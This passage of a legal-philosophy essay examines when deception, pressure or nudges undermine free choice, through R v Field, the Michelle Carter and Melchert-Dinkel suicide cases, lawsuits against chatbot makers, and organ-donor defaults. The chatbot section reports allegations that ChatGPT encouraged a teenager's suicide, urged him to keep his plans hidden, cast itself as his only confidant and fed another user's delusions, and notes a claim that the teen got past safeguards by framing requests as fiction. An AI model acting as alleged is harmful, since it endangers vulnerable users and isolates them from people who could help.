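Their main reason was that *Kennedy* applied. Field had ruthlessly deceived Farquhar, and Farquhar drank the whisky in the context of that deception, but there was no evidence that it led him to drink. Farquhar liked malt whisky and often drank it. He was not an alcoholic, so addiction had not made his decision less free. Nothing suggested that he thought he was in danger, or that he was counting on Field to rescue him. Field had not administered the whisky in the legal sense either, so what he did with it was legally no different from Kennedy handing over the syringe.

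The judges added that even if Field's hidden intention could make Farquhar's decision uninformed, the jury should have decided whether it did. The trial judge had taken this question from the jurors by telling them they could convict "even if Peter Farquhar agreed to drink it".

The directions also did not separate three ways of killing. The jury could convict if Field had given Farquhar drink "and/or" Dalmane "and/or" had suffocated him. If Field suffocated him, Farquhar made no choice. If Field secretly gave him Dalmane, Farquhar's decision to drink whisky was uninformed, because the sedative made the whisky much more dangerous. The judges said that proving this would have been "a perfectly straightforward way of charging murder". The case depends on Field's intention only if Farquhar knew everything he was swallowing. The jury never had to say which of these had happened.

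The court ordered a retrial but first allowed the prosecution to appeal, so that the Supreme Court could consider whether *Kennedy* needed rethinking after the later decisions about Field, Wallace and Rebelo. According to the Supreme Court's *R v Field (Respondent)* (2026), the hearing took place on 13 October 2026, and the interveners included Advocacy After Fatal Domestic Abuse and the Centre for Women's Justice.

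In December the Supreme Court ruled against the prosecution. LBC reports that the five justices found the trial judge's directions "wrong in law" and agreed there should be a retrial. Lord Leggatt said that the supplier's intentions do not determine whether someone makes an informed decision to drink alcohol or take a drug. A large amount of strong whisky is no more likely to kill someone because somebody hopes it will. Apart from believers in magic, he said, "no-one supposes that intentions cause events in the physical world".

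### Would he have drunk it if he had known?

One might object that Farquhar would not have accepted the whisky if he had known about the plan. He would have called the police. So his ignorance made a difference to what he did, in the sense that knowing the truth would have stopped him.

But almost any shocking discovery would have stopped Farquhar from drinking. If Field had been an affectionate partner who had secretly burgled the neighbours, learning this over dinner might also have stopped him. It would not follow that Farquhar drank because he believed Field was not a burglar. Just as Jimmy could want the dollar but wiggle his ears only to make his sister laugh, Farquhar could falsely believe that Field loved him but drink the whisky only because he liked whisky.

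Learning of the plan would also have given Farquhar evidence about the drink. If a man who has done a lot of research on alcohol and sedatives expects a drink to kill you, you have good reason to think it dangerous. But if Farquhar already understood the danger, he would have learned nothing new about the whisky from Field's intention, and if he did not, he was uninformed about the danger whatever Field intended.

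Lord Leggatt's remark is a less convincing answer to the 2021 judges, who thought Field's intention meant that nobody would call an ambulance, not that it made the whisky stronger. Lord Leggatt also says that acts done to further intentions have physical consequences. Failing to call for help can have them too. If Farquhar took it for granted that Field would help him, he was mistaken about a real feature of his situation.

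Farquhar could also have relied on Field without thinking about being rescued, just as a person crossing a bridge relies on its being sound even if she never thinks about it collapsing. So the lack of evidence that he had such thoughts doesn't show that he wasn't relying on Field. But it does make reliance hard to prove, and he had evidently drunk whisky many times without needing rescue. The swimmer, by contrast, had received a promise that addressed the specific danger he faced. On the evidence about Farquhar, the 2026 court was probably right to treat the two cases differently.

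### Reasoning well from a false premise

Field's deceit had a clearer effect on Farquhar's will. Farquhar thought he had found a partner who loved him, and it made sense to provide for such a person. He made the decision himself, and it was responsive to reasons, since he would presumably have changed his mind if he had read Field's notebooks. Field only had to hide the notebooks from him, not damage his ability to respond to reasons.

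Deceit can thus work through a person's choice as fully as honest argument does. If Anna lies to Ben that the trains aren't running, she relies on his ability to work out that he should take the bus home. A better reasoner would be easier to steer this way, unless he checked whether the trains were running. What, then, is wrong with Ben's choice, or with what Anna does to him?

One answer is that Anna has given Ben a false reason. He takes the bus because he thinks there are no trains, but there are. This explains why the choice is flawed by his own standards, since he wanted the best way home and may have missed it. It does not explain what Anna did wrong, because if she had been honestly mistaken, Ben would have had the same false reason but no cause to feel used.

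Another answer is that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. "Bypass" suits the button that makes Plum egoistic and the sedatives that Field put in Farquhar's food, but it does not suit a lie, which works through the victim's reasoning. "Subvert" is more promising. When things kept disappearing from where he had left them, Farquhar had good reason to suspect that his memory was failing, and so had less reason to trust the memories and perceptions that might have exposed Field. Field was using Farquhar's reasoning to weaken it. But Anna's lie about the trains leaves Ben as good at reasoning as before. If it subverts his capacities, it does so only by leading him to a false belief, which brings us back to false reasons.

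In "Manipulative Actions" (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at what the influencer is trying to do. He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that someone else can adjust. Each has an ideal setting: beliefs should be true, desires should fit the person's reasons, and emotions should suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively if she tries to move another person's levers away from the settings she considers ideal for him. This distinguishes the honest Anna from the lying one, because only the honest one is trying to give Ben a belief she thinks is true.

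Noggle's account also explains how someone can manipulate without deceiving. If Field's own story about the bottle were true, he would have told Farquhar nothing false about the whisky, but he would have been trying to make a man who had resolved not to drink want a drink more than he had reason to. The difficulty is that the account relies on the influencer's own standards. If a preacher sincerely believes that his congregation ought to be terrified of damnation, then on Noggle's account he does not manipulate them by terrifying them, even if their terror is baseless and he could have reasoned with them instead.

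Michael Klenk, in "(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless" (2021), holds that manipulators choose a method because it works and are indifferent to whether it reveals reasons to the target. This fits a salesman who says whatever closes the sale and has never tried to find out whether it is true. He may have no view about what the customer ought to believe, so it is hard to say that he is moving her belief away from his ideal. On Klenk's account, he is manipulative even if everything he says happens to be correct. The account may be too broad, though. A man who wears his best suit to an interview to make a good impression isn't trying to reveal reasons for hiring him, and few people would call him manipulative.

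Moti Gorin gives an example in which the influencer relies on good arguments. James wants Jacques dead because it would help his own career. He knows that Jacques thinks life would be meaningless if God did not exist, so he gives Jacques arguments against God's existence that James himself finds convincing. Jacques accepts them and kills himself. James does not lie about God or bypass Jacques's reasoning. Klenk can still call James manipulative, because James chose the arguments for their effect and did not care whether they helped Jacques see what he had reason to do.

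This seems a fair verdict on James, but it does not settle whether Jacques chose freely. A kind but tactless friend might have given him the same arguments, and he would have weighed them the same way. If he was too distressed to think clearly, he would have been so with the friend too. Noggle's and Klenk's accounts mainly help us judge influencers, whereas in the law of causation the question is about the target's decision. The trial judge's direction mixed the two questions, because it let Field's intentions determine whether Farquhar's decision was informed.

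### The drink, its dangers and the other man's motives

Aristotle lists the particular things a person may be ignorant of when he acts, including what he is doing, what he is acting on, what instrument he is using and what the result will be. For example, a man may give someone a drink to save that person's life, but kill him instead. The list does not include what other people hope to gain from the act.

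In the clearest cases, the person acting does not know what he is doing. If Field secretly put Dalmane in the whisky, Farquhar knowingly drank whisky but did not knowingly take a sedative. All the courts could agree about this case. The case would be the same even if Field had told no lies that evening, because he would have relied on Farquhar's not knowing what was in the glass.

Mistakes about risk are harder to classify. In *Lawrance*, the lie about the vasectomy exposed a woman to a risk of pregnancy that she had tried to avoid, and the court still held that she had consented to sex. That decision is open to doubt, but even if it was right, its reasoning should not extend to a death. When we ask whether someone's own decision explains his death, the danger of dying is the most important thing for him to know about. If Farquhar had knowingly taken whisky with Dalmane after Field assured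 him that the combination was safe, he would have been mistaken about that danger.

Another person's motives matter when they are part of the target's reason for acting. Farquhar changed his will because he thought Field loved him, so the false belief about Field undermined that decision directly, but it was not clearly his reason for drinking whisky. The same lie can therefore make one choice defective and leave another much as it would have been anyway. This also shows why *Monica* is unsatisfactory. An activist who has a relationship with a man because she thinks he shares her cause may care far more about who he is and what he wants than about any physical feature of the sex. If the law excludes her mistake, it can't be because the mistake was irrelevant to her choice.

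Immanuel Kant gives a different reason for caring about hidden motives. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he considers a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he never will. The lender cannot possibly agree to this way of treating him, because he does not know what the borrower is doing. The same is true of Farquhar, whether or not Field's affection had anything to do with his taste for whisky. Farquhar may have made an informed decision to drink, but he had no chance to decide whether to take part in Field's plan.

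## Messages urging a suicide: when words are held to cause an act

Michelle Carter openly told her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, that he should kill himself, whereas Field hid his plan from Farquhar. Roy killed himself in July 2014, when he was 18 and she was 17. Under the rule that Field's trial judge gave the jury, Roy's decision would have been the only legal cause of his death, because he knew what Carter wanted. A Massachusetts judge still convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, although she was miles away when Roy died and had used only words.

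Carter and Roy rarely saw each other but exchanged a vast number of text messages, many of them about his mental illness. Between October 2012 and July 2014 he attempted suicide several times, and each time he stopped or sought help. At first Carter urged him to get treatment. In June 2014, when she was about to enter a psychiatric hospital for an eating disorder, she asked him to come too. After he refused, she instead used her messages to help him plan his death, assure him that his family would accept it, make him promise to go through with it and scold him when he put it off.

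### The final instruction

Judge Lawrence Moniz heard the case without a jury. He found that Carter's conduct between 30 June and 12 July was wanton and reckless, which in Massachusetts law means it carried a high likelihood of substantial harm. But he did not find that her messages in this period caused Roy's death. Roy had done the research, made the preparations and begun the attempt himself, which Moniz called "self-causation".

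Moniz thought the situation changed when Roy became frightened and broke off the attempt while in contact with Carter by phone. She knew about his doubts and fears but told him to go back, and he did. Having put him in danger, she had a duty to help him, but she did not call the police or his family, or tell him to stop. Moniz found that her instruction and her failure to help were wanton and reckless and caused his death.

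Carter's lawyers had tried to prevent the trial. In the *Michelle Carter Reply Brief* (2016), they argued that she had neither physically harmed Roy nor threatened to. They also accused the prosecution of using manslaughter to get around the Massachusetts legislature, which had never made encouraging suicide a crime. The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, answered in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2016) that manslaughter does not require a physical act, and that words can sometimes "overcome a person's willpower to live". It cited the constant pressure Carter had put on Roy, his fragile mental state and her "virtual" presence by phone. The court thought that in these circumstances her last instruction could have had a "coercive quality", so that his going back was not an independent act that broke the causal chain. It upheld her conviction in 2019.

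The court in *Carter* could cite its own older cases. In 1961 it had held that a jury could convict a man of manslaughter for taunting his suicidal wife, handing her the means and telling her how to use it. In 1963 it upheld the convictions of two men who had played a potentially fatal game of chance with a third, who died. Nobody had forced him to play, but the court thought it was enough that the players had encouraged one another. The 1963 decision goes further than *Carter* because it does not require that anyone's will was overcome, and it is hard to reconcile with *Kennedy*.

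Moniz also discussed an 1816 case in which a prisoner was tried for murder because he had urged the man in the next cell, who was due to hang about six hours later, to kill himself. The jury acquitted the prisoner, but Moniz used the case to show that it does not matter whether the victim would soon have died anyway. Carter claimed that she told Roy to go back because he would only have tried again the next day. Even if she was right, her instruction could still be a cause of his death that evening, just as an offer can cause Jimmy to wiggle his ears when his sister was about to make the same offer.

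### What the evidence showed

Nobody recorded what Carter and Roy said to each other during the attempt, but phone records show two calls of more than forty minutes each. The account of her instruction comes from a message she sent to a friend two months later, saying that Roy had got scared and she had told him to go back. Her lawyers objected that nothing corroborated this. The court replied that Massachusetts law requires only some other evidence that the crime was real, and pointed to Roy's death, the earlier messages and the fact that the two were talking at the time. Photographs of the scene also matched her description of what she had heard.

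This evidence makes her account believable, but none of it independently shows that Roy stopped or what she said when he did. Two days before he died, Carter told friends that he was missing, although she was in contact with him. The prosecution took this as a sign that she wanted their attention, which is another reason to be cautious about her account. Someone who invents one dramatic story for her friends may exaggerate another, although it would be strange to invent one that made her responsible for a death.

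If her account is true, it is strong evidence that her instruction made the difference, because Roy had stopped or sought help in every earlier attempt and had begun to do so again. That makes her a cause of his death in the broad sense. Showing that she overcame his will requires further evidence. His illness, his reliance on her and the little time he had to think all support that claim. But he had resisted her many times, and early on the day he died he had answered her demands by saying he was going back to sleep.

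The court seems to have inferred coercion from the finding that Carter caused Roy's death. Her lawyers pointed out that Moniz, in explaining his verdict, never expressly found that her words had coerced Roy. The court answered that his finding of causation "includes the concept of coercion, in the sense of overpowering the victim's will". But the coercion was supposed to explain why Carter, and not Roy himself, had caused the death. If the only reason to think she overpowered his will is the finding that she caused his death, the coercion cannot support that finding. An appeal court has to ask only whether a judge could reasonably have reached his verdict on the evidence, and perhaps Moniz could. Still, the evidence that Roy would have lived without her instruction is much stronger than the evidence that he could not have refused it.

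### Assisting and encouraging in Minnesota

Minnesota, unlike Massachusetts, had a statute against encouraging suicide. According to Justia's *Minnesota Court Rules First Amendment Protects Encouraging Suicide* (2014), it provided up to 15 years in prison for anyone who intentionally "advises, encourages, or assists" a suicide. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, looked for suicidal people on the internet and urged two of them, Mark Drybrough and Nadia Kajouji, to kill themselves. Drybrough died in England in 2005 and Kajouji in Canada in 2008. Because the statute made the influence itself a crime, prosecutors did not need to prove that Melchert-Dinkel had committed homicide.

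The Minnesota Court of Appeals (2012) called Melchert-Dinkel's messages "coercive" and held that the constitutional right to free speech did not protect them. The Minnesota Supreme Court disagreed in part. Its *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) allows the state to prosecute someone for assisting a suicide, even by speech, but not for encouraging or advising one. Bloomberg Law's *Helping Someone Kill Himself Is Illegal* (2014) explains that the judges thought a ban on encouragement would also make general discussion of suicide a crime. They reversed the convictions and sent the case back because the trial court had not specifically found that he had assisted either death. In a later case against an organisation, the Minnesota Court of Appeals' *FEN v State* (2016) held that speech counts as assistance only if it enables a suicide and is aimed at a specific person, and that expressing a moral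 view or offering general comfort is not enough.

The distinction between assisting and encouraging a suicide has little to do with whether anyone's will was overcome. Someone who calmly answers one practical question from a determined adult may be assisting him, while someone who pleads with a frightened teenager for months, but gives no practical help, is only encouraging him. Minnesota's rule permits persuasion and punishes providing the means, which Hart and Honoré saw as usually the weaker connection. There may be good reasons for this, since courts can identify practical help more easily than improper pressure, but they concern protecting speech.

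Carter's final instruction looks like encouragement, although her part in the planning may have been assistance. Massachusetts could punish her for the instruction only because its court held that the instruction had caused Roy's death. Courts in both states accept that free speech does not protect words that are an integral part of a crime. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that this exception did not cover the speech banned by the state's statute, while the Massachusetts court held that it did cover Carter's words, because she committed manslaughter through them. If her words did not cause Roy's death, both the conviction and this argument against her free-speech defence fail.

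### Choice and pressure

An obvious objection to *Carter* is that Roy chose to go back. He knew what would happen, and nobody physically forced him. According to this objection, if he chose to go back, Carter's words did not cause him to do it.

In the broad sense of "cause", this is a false dilemma, as Jimmy's case shows. In the narrow sense, Carter cannot have caused a free choice, but the objection does not show that Roy's choice was free. The usual reply is that a choice can be more or less free. Illness, fear, exhaustion and dependence on another person can make someone less able to weigh what he is doing, and a speaker can exploit these conditions. Even the Lords in *Kennedy* made exceptions for the vulnerable.

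This reply seems correct, but it gives courts no way to judge how much pressure is too much. When Carter's lawyers asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, they complained that the Massachusetts court had provided no criteria for separating manslaughter from acceptable involvement in a suicide. The Massachusetts court had said only that its ruling did not cover a doctor, relative or friend who discusses the end of life with a mature adult who is terminally ill. That is reassuring about such discussions, but it leaves open the many cases that fall between them and Carter's.

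Anyone who gives this reply must also explain how the pressure made Roy's choice less free. Carter did not deceive him about the danger. She also did not take away his alternatives, as Wallace took away van Dongen's, because Roy could have stayed where he was. If his choice was not free, it must be because he could not weigh the matter or act on his conclusion.

Moniz criticised Carter for not giving Roy one more instruction, to stop. Her silence could have contributed to his death only if he might well have obeyed. If he would have continued or stopped as she told him, whatever reasons she gave, then his act depended on her wishes and hardly at all on the reasons for and against it, and it would be fair to say that she caused it in the narrow sense. But if a call from his mother would have stopped him, then he was still responsive to reasons, and Carter used his trust in her to give him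 a terrible one. The evidence does not show which of these is true.

### Families against chatbot companies

Several families have sued companies whose chatbots, they say, led a relative to suicide. Most of the claims seek damages for negligence or a defective product. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, and a California jury can divide responsibility for a harm between the parties. The idea that choice comes in degrees is therefore easier to apply in these cases than in a criminal trial, where the jury must either convict or acquit.

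One of the earliest suits is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in Florida against the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the claim is that a 14-year-old killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the suit. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury would decide that question.

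In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself and gave him instructions. Orlins's *Objection* reviews their complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The complaint also alleges that when Adam wrote that he wanted his family to notice his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep them hidden.

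OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes its answer, which attributes the harm, "in whole or in part", to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. As Thubron and Orlins report, OpenAI says Adam broke its terms of service, got round its safeguards by claiming to be writing a story, had experienced suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and had sought help from people who ignored him. It also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis services more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replies that OpenAI is blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to work.

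Breaking the terms of service does not make the boy's decision to die free or informed. His earlier suicidal thoughts are more relevant, because he might have killed himself without ChatGPT, but they do not show that he would have. Roy had such thoughts too. If ChatGPT repeatedly gave the boy reasons to seek help, that would count against the claim that its replies only pushed him toward suicide. But OpenAI says the family quoted his conversations selectively, and the full logs it submitted are under seal. By December 2026, no reported ruling had determined what caused his death.

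Many similar claims are now before the courts in San Francisco. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued the company in October 2026.

Even a single series of conversations may be hard to treat as one cause. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions and convinced him that she was trying to kill him, and that neither death would have happened without it. Her estate is suing separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 the federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed both suits to continue.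 He reasoned that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide, and he did not answer either question. The distinction is sensible, since a man's false belief that he is in danger can explain why he kills someone else without explaining why he kills himself.

The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, describes an influence closer to argument. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he had started reading Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months the replies led him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports the further allegation that these conversations convinced him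 that life was suffering and death was freedom. The family says a police investigation found no history of mental illness and identified the conversations as a contributing factor. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions.

Even if all this is true, a contributing factor is a cause only in the broad sense. Gorin's Jacques also kills himself because of arguments about the meaning of life, and it is unclear whether his choice is free. The complaint addresses this by appealing to Mathias's age, arguing that developing minds are not equipped to handle a product designed to keep users engaged.

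### Persuading and overpowering

Carter, Melchert-Dinkel and the chatbots are all supposed to have influenced people by words alone. Whether words persuade a person or overpower him depends partly on how often he hears them. Repeating a demand adds no new reason to comply. If someone rejects it ten times and gives in at the eleventh, he may have been worn down, or he may have taken the persistence as evidence that the speaker was serious, so repetition doesn't prove that he was overpowered. The figure of 1,275 mentions of suicide is even weaker evidence on its own, because a reply that recommends a crisis line may also mention suicide.

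Dependence makes repetition more effective. Roy could have ignored a stranger, but Carter was his closest confidant and perhaps the only person he confided in while planning his death. The Raine complaint alleges that ChatGPT's replies presented it as the only one who understood Adam. People often rely on a doctor or a spouse without losing their freedom, but they can usually ask someone else. A person with only one adviser has no other advice to compare, and the problem is worse if that adviser tells him to keep their conversations secret.

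The target's condition also matters, and either side in a lawsuit can use it. Illness or youth makes it easier to believe that words overpowered the target, but illness also offers another explanation of the death. The two explanations can both be true, just as Lewis's guest dies both because of his allergy and because of what his host serves him. A speaker who knows about the vulnerability, as Carter did, is more to blame for exploiting it, but her knowledge does not make her words harder to resist.

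Perhaps the most useful question is whether the person had a chance to reflect, and whether the speaker wanted him to. Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died. That is a long time to reconsider, unless he spent much of it in the same conversation. Roy had only minutes, with Carter on the phone. Someone who trusts her arguments can give the other person time to think them over, but Carter had told Roy that he was thinking too much and should just act. He survived the earlier nights when he put the decision off, and she kept complaining about those delays.

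## Organ donor defaults: influence without argument or threat

A government that wants more organ donors can pass a law that makes every adult a donor unless he or she objects. It doesn't have to plead with anyone the way Carter pleaded with Roy for weeks. A rule that sets what happens if a person does nothing is called a *default*. Under an opt-in rule, people who do nothing are not donors, and under an opt-out rule they are. Neither rule involves a threat or an argument, and anyone can refuse to be a donor.

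Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made defaults famous in *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as a change in how a choice is set up that predictably steers people without removing any option or much changing their economic incentives. Some philosophers think a default bypasses people's reasoning, since it appears to give them nothing to consider. Others think it does give them a reason.

### Three ways to ask

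Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published the best-known experiment in 2003. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that the state did not count them as donors, and could confirm or change this. A second group read that the state did count them as donors, and had the same choice. A third group had no default and had to choose.

| Default | Agreed to donate |
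|---|---|
| Not a donor (opt-in) | 42% |
| Donor (opt-out) | 82% |
| None | 79% |

If we take the group with no default as the baseline, the opt-in rule changed people's answers, with about 37 fewer in every hundred agreeing to donate. The opt-out rule, which people usually think of as the nudge, produced a result that did not differ significantly from the baseline. According to *Putting public policy defaults to the test*, Thaler and Sunstein themselves favour making people choose, and speculate that this could produce as many registered donors as an opt-out rule. The result from the group with no default gives this some support, although the groups were small and the choice was imaginary.

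Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the four with opt-in rules, between 4 and 28 per cent of people had consented. In the seven with opt-out rules, the rate ranged from 86 per cent in Sweden to almost 100 per cent in Austria. Persuasion had much less effect. In 1998 the Netherlands, a country of under 16 million people, sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, and the consent rate did not change.

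Everyone in the experiment answered a question, whereas Austria's 99.98 per cent are the people who have not objected, many of whom may never have thought about it. The law has not got those who never thought about it to do anything. They do nothing, just as they would have under an opt-in rule, and the law now treats this as consent. We can ask whether a default brought about someone's choice only if they made one.

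### From the register to the hospital

A person on the register may still never become a donor. The family may object, doctors may hesitate to rely on presumed consent, or no suitable patient may need the organs. Johnson and Goldstein therefore looked at donations from people who had died, from 1991 to 2001. After allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, they estimated that an opt-out rule raised the rate from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, or about 16 per cent. Gimbel and colleagues had earlier estimated a 56 per cent increase in an analysis that covered more of Eastern Europe. Both increases are far smaller than the gap between the registers.

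Comparisons of countries with different laws may miss other differences between those countries, so following a country that changes its law is more informative. Dallacker and colleagues (2024) did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, and found that switching to an opt-out rule did not increase donations from deceased donors. A review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), gives a more hopeful view of opt-out laws, but describes them as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that obtain and transplant organs.

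The weak effect on donations is not very surprising. A signed donor card gives a family some evidence of what the dead person wanted, but a failure to object gives them hardly any.

### How large is the effect on choices?

There is much more evidence about choices themselves. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect by the usual conventions, but the results varied widely between studies.

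Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges of every kind and found an average effect of 0.43. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results may be too high. Later that year, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a statistical model of this bias and found a corrected average of 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14.

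This seriously weakens general claims that nudges work, but an average over reminders, labels and defaults does not tell us much about defaults. Because the results varied so much, Maier and colleagues allowed that some nudges might be effective. In *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, Lemken reviews 61 studies and concludes that design matters even among defaults. The same bias may well have inflated the figure of 0.68.

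A single well-designed trial is better evidence that defaults can have large effects. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50 per cent to whatever employees saved.

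### Why people keep the default

Johnson and Goldstein suggested three explanations. The first is effort. In many countries, changing one's status means filling in a form or writing a letter, and even thinking about one's own death is unpleasant. The second is that people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. Someone who starts as a donor may see leaving the register as a loss, while someone who starts outside it may see joining as one. The third is that people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.

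McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) tested the third explanation. They asked some participants to play policymakers and choose a default. Those who were willing to donate their own organs, and thought that others ought to, were more likely to make donation the default. Other participants had to guess policymakers' views from the defaults those policymakers had chosen. They inferred that a policymaker who chose the donor default was more likely to be a donor and to think that people ought to donate. People therefore learn something about a policymaker's opinion from the default.

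*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a replication with 602 Americans, added a policymaker who set no default. Participants drew conclusions about this policymaker's attitudes too. They also saw not enrolling people by default as closer to setting no default than enrolling them by default was. Tannenbaum, in *A Reasons-based Framework for Understanding Default Effects*, similarly attributes the stronger pull of automatic enrolment to a difference in what the two defaults signal.

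If this were the whole explanation, Johnson and Goldstein's opt-in group should have answered much like the group with no default, since leaving people off a register is hardly a recommendation. Instead, the opt-out group resembled the group with no default. Perhaps so many people already favoured donation that a recommendation to donate could have little effect. But that does not explain why the opt-in rule kept so many participants from becoming donors. The effort of switching can't explain it either, since it took one click, but a reluctance to give something up might.

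The employees in Afghanistan also complicate the third explanation. Blumenstock and colleagues ran further experiments on why the default had worked, and concluded that it was mostly because people put off immediate burdens and find it tiring to think through different savings plans. Yet the employees did not simply forget about the account. After the study ended, those who had been enrolled automatically were more likely to make an active decision to save.

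### Do nudges bypass reasoning or give reasons?

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that many nudges work by exploiting flaws in human decision-making, such as inertia. They accept that a nudged person keeps all her options. But her choice partly reflects the tactics of whoever arranged them, and not only her own evaluation of them, so she has less control over her deliberation. Honest persuasion does not have this defect, because it gives her something to evaluate.

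Defenders of nudging often reply that flaws of this kind will affect people's choices anyway, so someone may as well put them to good use. Neil Levy rejects the assumption, shared by both sides, that nudges work by exploiting such flaws. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he argues that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to a mental process whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. Setting a default is a way of recommending an option. It is rational to be guided by recommendations, especially on subjects one knows little about, and nobody thinks it irrational to pick a dish because the waiter suggested it.

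Levy applies this to a study in which Aberegg, Haponik and Terry (2005) described a patient to lung specialists. Of those asked whether to order a scan, 54 per cent said yes. Other specialists read that a doctor in the emergency department had already ordered the scan, and only 29 per cent of them cancelled it. If they had gone by the symptoms alone, about 46 per cent should have cancelled it. The researchers called this a bias. Levy answers that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs, and that it was reasonable to give it some weight.

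He explains in the same way the finding that people rely more on defaults when they are tired or distracted. A tired person is temporarily a worse judge, so she has more reason to defer to somebody else's view, and her reliance on the default need not be a sign of laziness.

Levy draws here on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) objects to justifying nudging by people's supposed irrationality, because this blames individual minds and distracts attention from the institutions that steer them. Gigerenzer does not object to nudging itself.

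On Levy's view, a default can still wrong people. A company that makes its worst insurance policy the default gives its customers a bad reason, much as a liar does. Under the theories we applied to Field, whether this counts as manipulation would depend on what the company was trying to do, or on whether it cared about its customers' reasons at all.

This account of the lung specialists is attractive, but it is less convincing about voters. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a small advantage, and Levy thinks voters probably take the order as an implicit recommendation. But in Australia, officials draw the order by lot, so nobody is recommending anything. Levy says that a process for responding to reasons has misfired here. That may be true, but a voter influenced by the order has still not received a reason to vote for the first name.

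### Taking the recommendation away

If a default works as a recommendation, it should lose its influence when people distrust whoever set it. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2015) tested this in a laboratory in *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*. Participants had to decide whether a set of nine cards contained more red cards or more black ones. Each had private information, good or poor, as did another participant, the default setter, who selected one colour as the default. In one version of the game, the setter gained when the others chose correctly. The setter's interests partly coincided with theirs in a second version and conflicted with them in a third.

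| Setter's interests | Defaults that matched the setter's information | Defaults accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 98% | 90% |
| Partly shared | 75% | 74% |
| Conflicting | 56% | 58% |

Participants had only two colours to choose from, so someone who ignored the default would still end up with it about half the time. An acceptance rate of 58 per cent therefore suggests that a distrusted default had little influence. Participants with very good information almost always rejected a default that contradicted it, whoever had set it. These results fit Levy's account well. The exceptions were people with middling information, who followed distrusted defaults slightly too often and lost money as a result, and people who did badly on a test of reflective thinking.

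But a coloured card is a good subject for testimony, because there is a right answer, the setter may know it, and people have no feelings about it. *Communicating through Defaults* (2025), the published version of the research, reports a second experiment in which people followed defaults more often than equally informative advice. If a default were only advice in another form, the two should have had the same effect.

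A more direct test is to tell people that the default is not a recommendation. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, did this with an imaginary advance directive, a document in which people state what medical treatment they would want if they were dying and too ill to say. The participants were graduates of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, with an average age of about 50. For each of five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube, the form had an answer already ticked. The ticked answers favoured comfort for half the participants and prolonging life for the other half.

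Some participants read a warning before they began. It explained what defaults are and said that the researchers had divided people into two groups, whose forms had opposite answers ticked. The others read this only after they had finished. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table gives the average share of answers that favoured comfort.

| | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Difference |
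|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| After an advance warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Blank form, after a late warning | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

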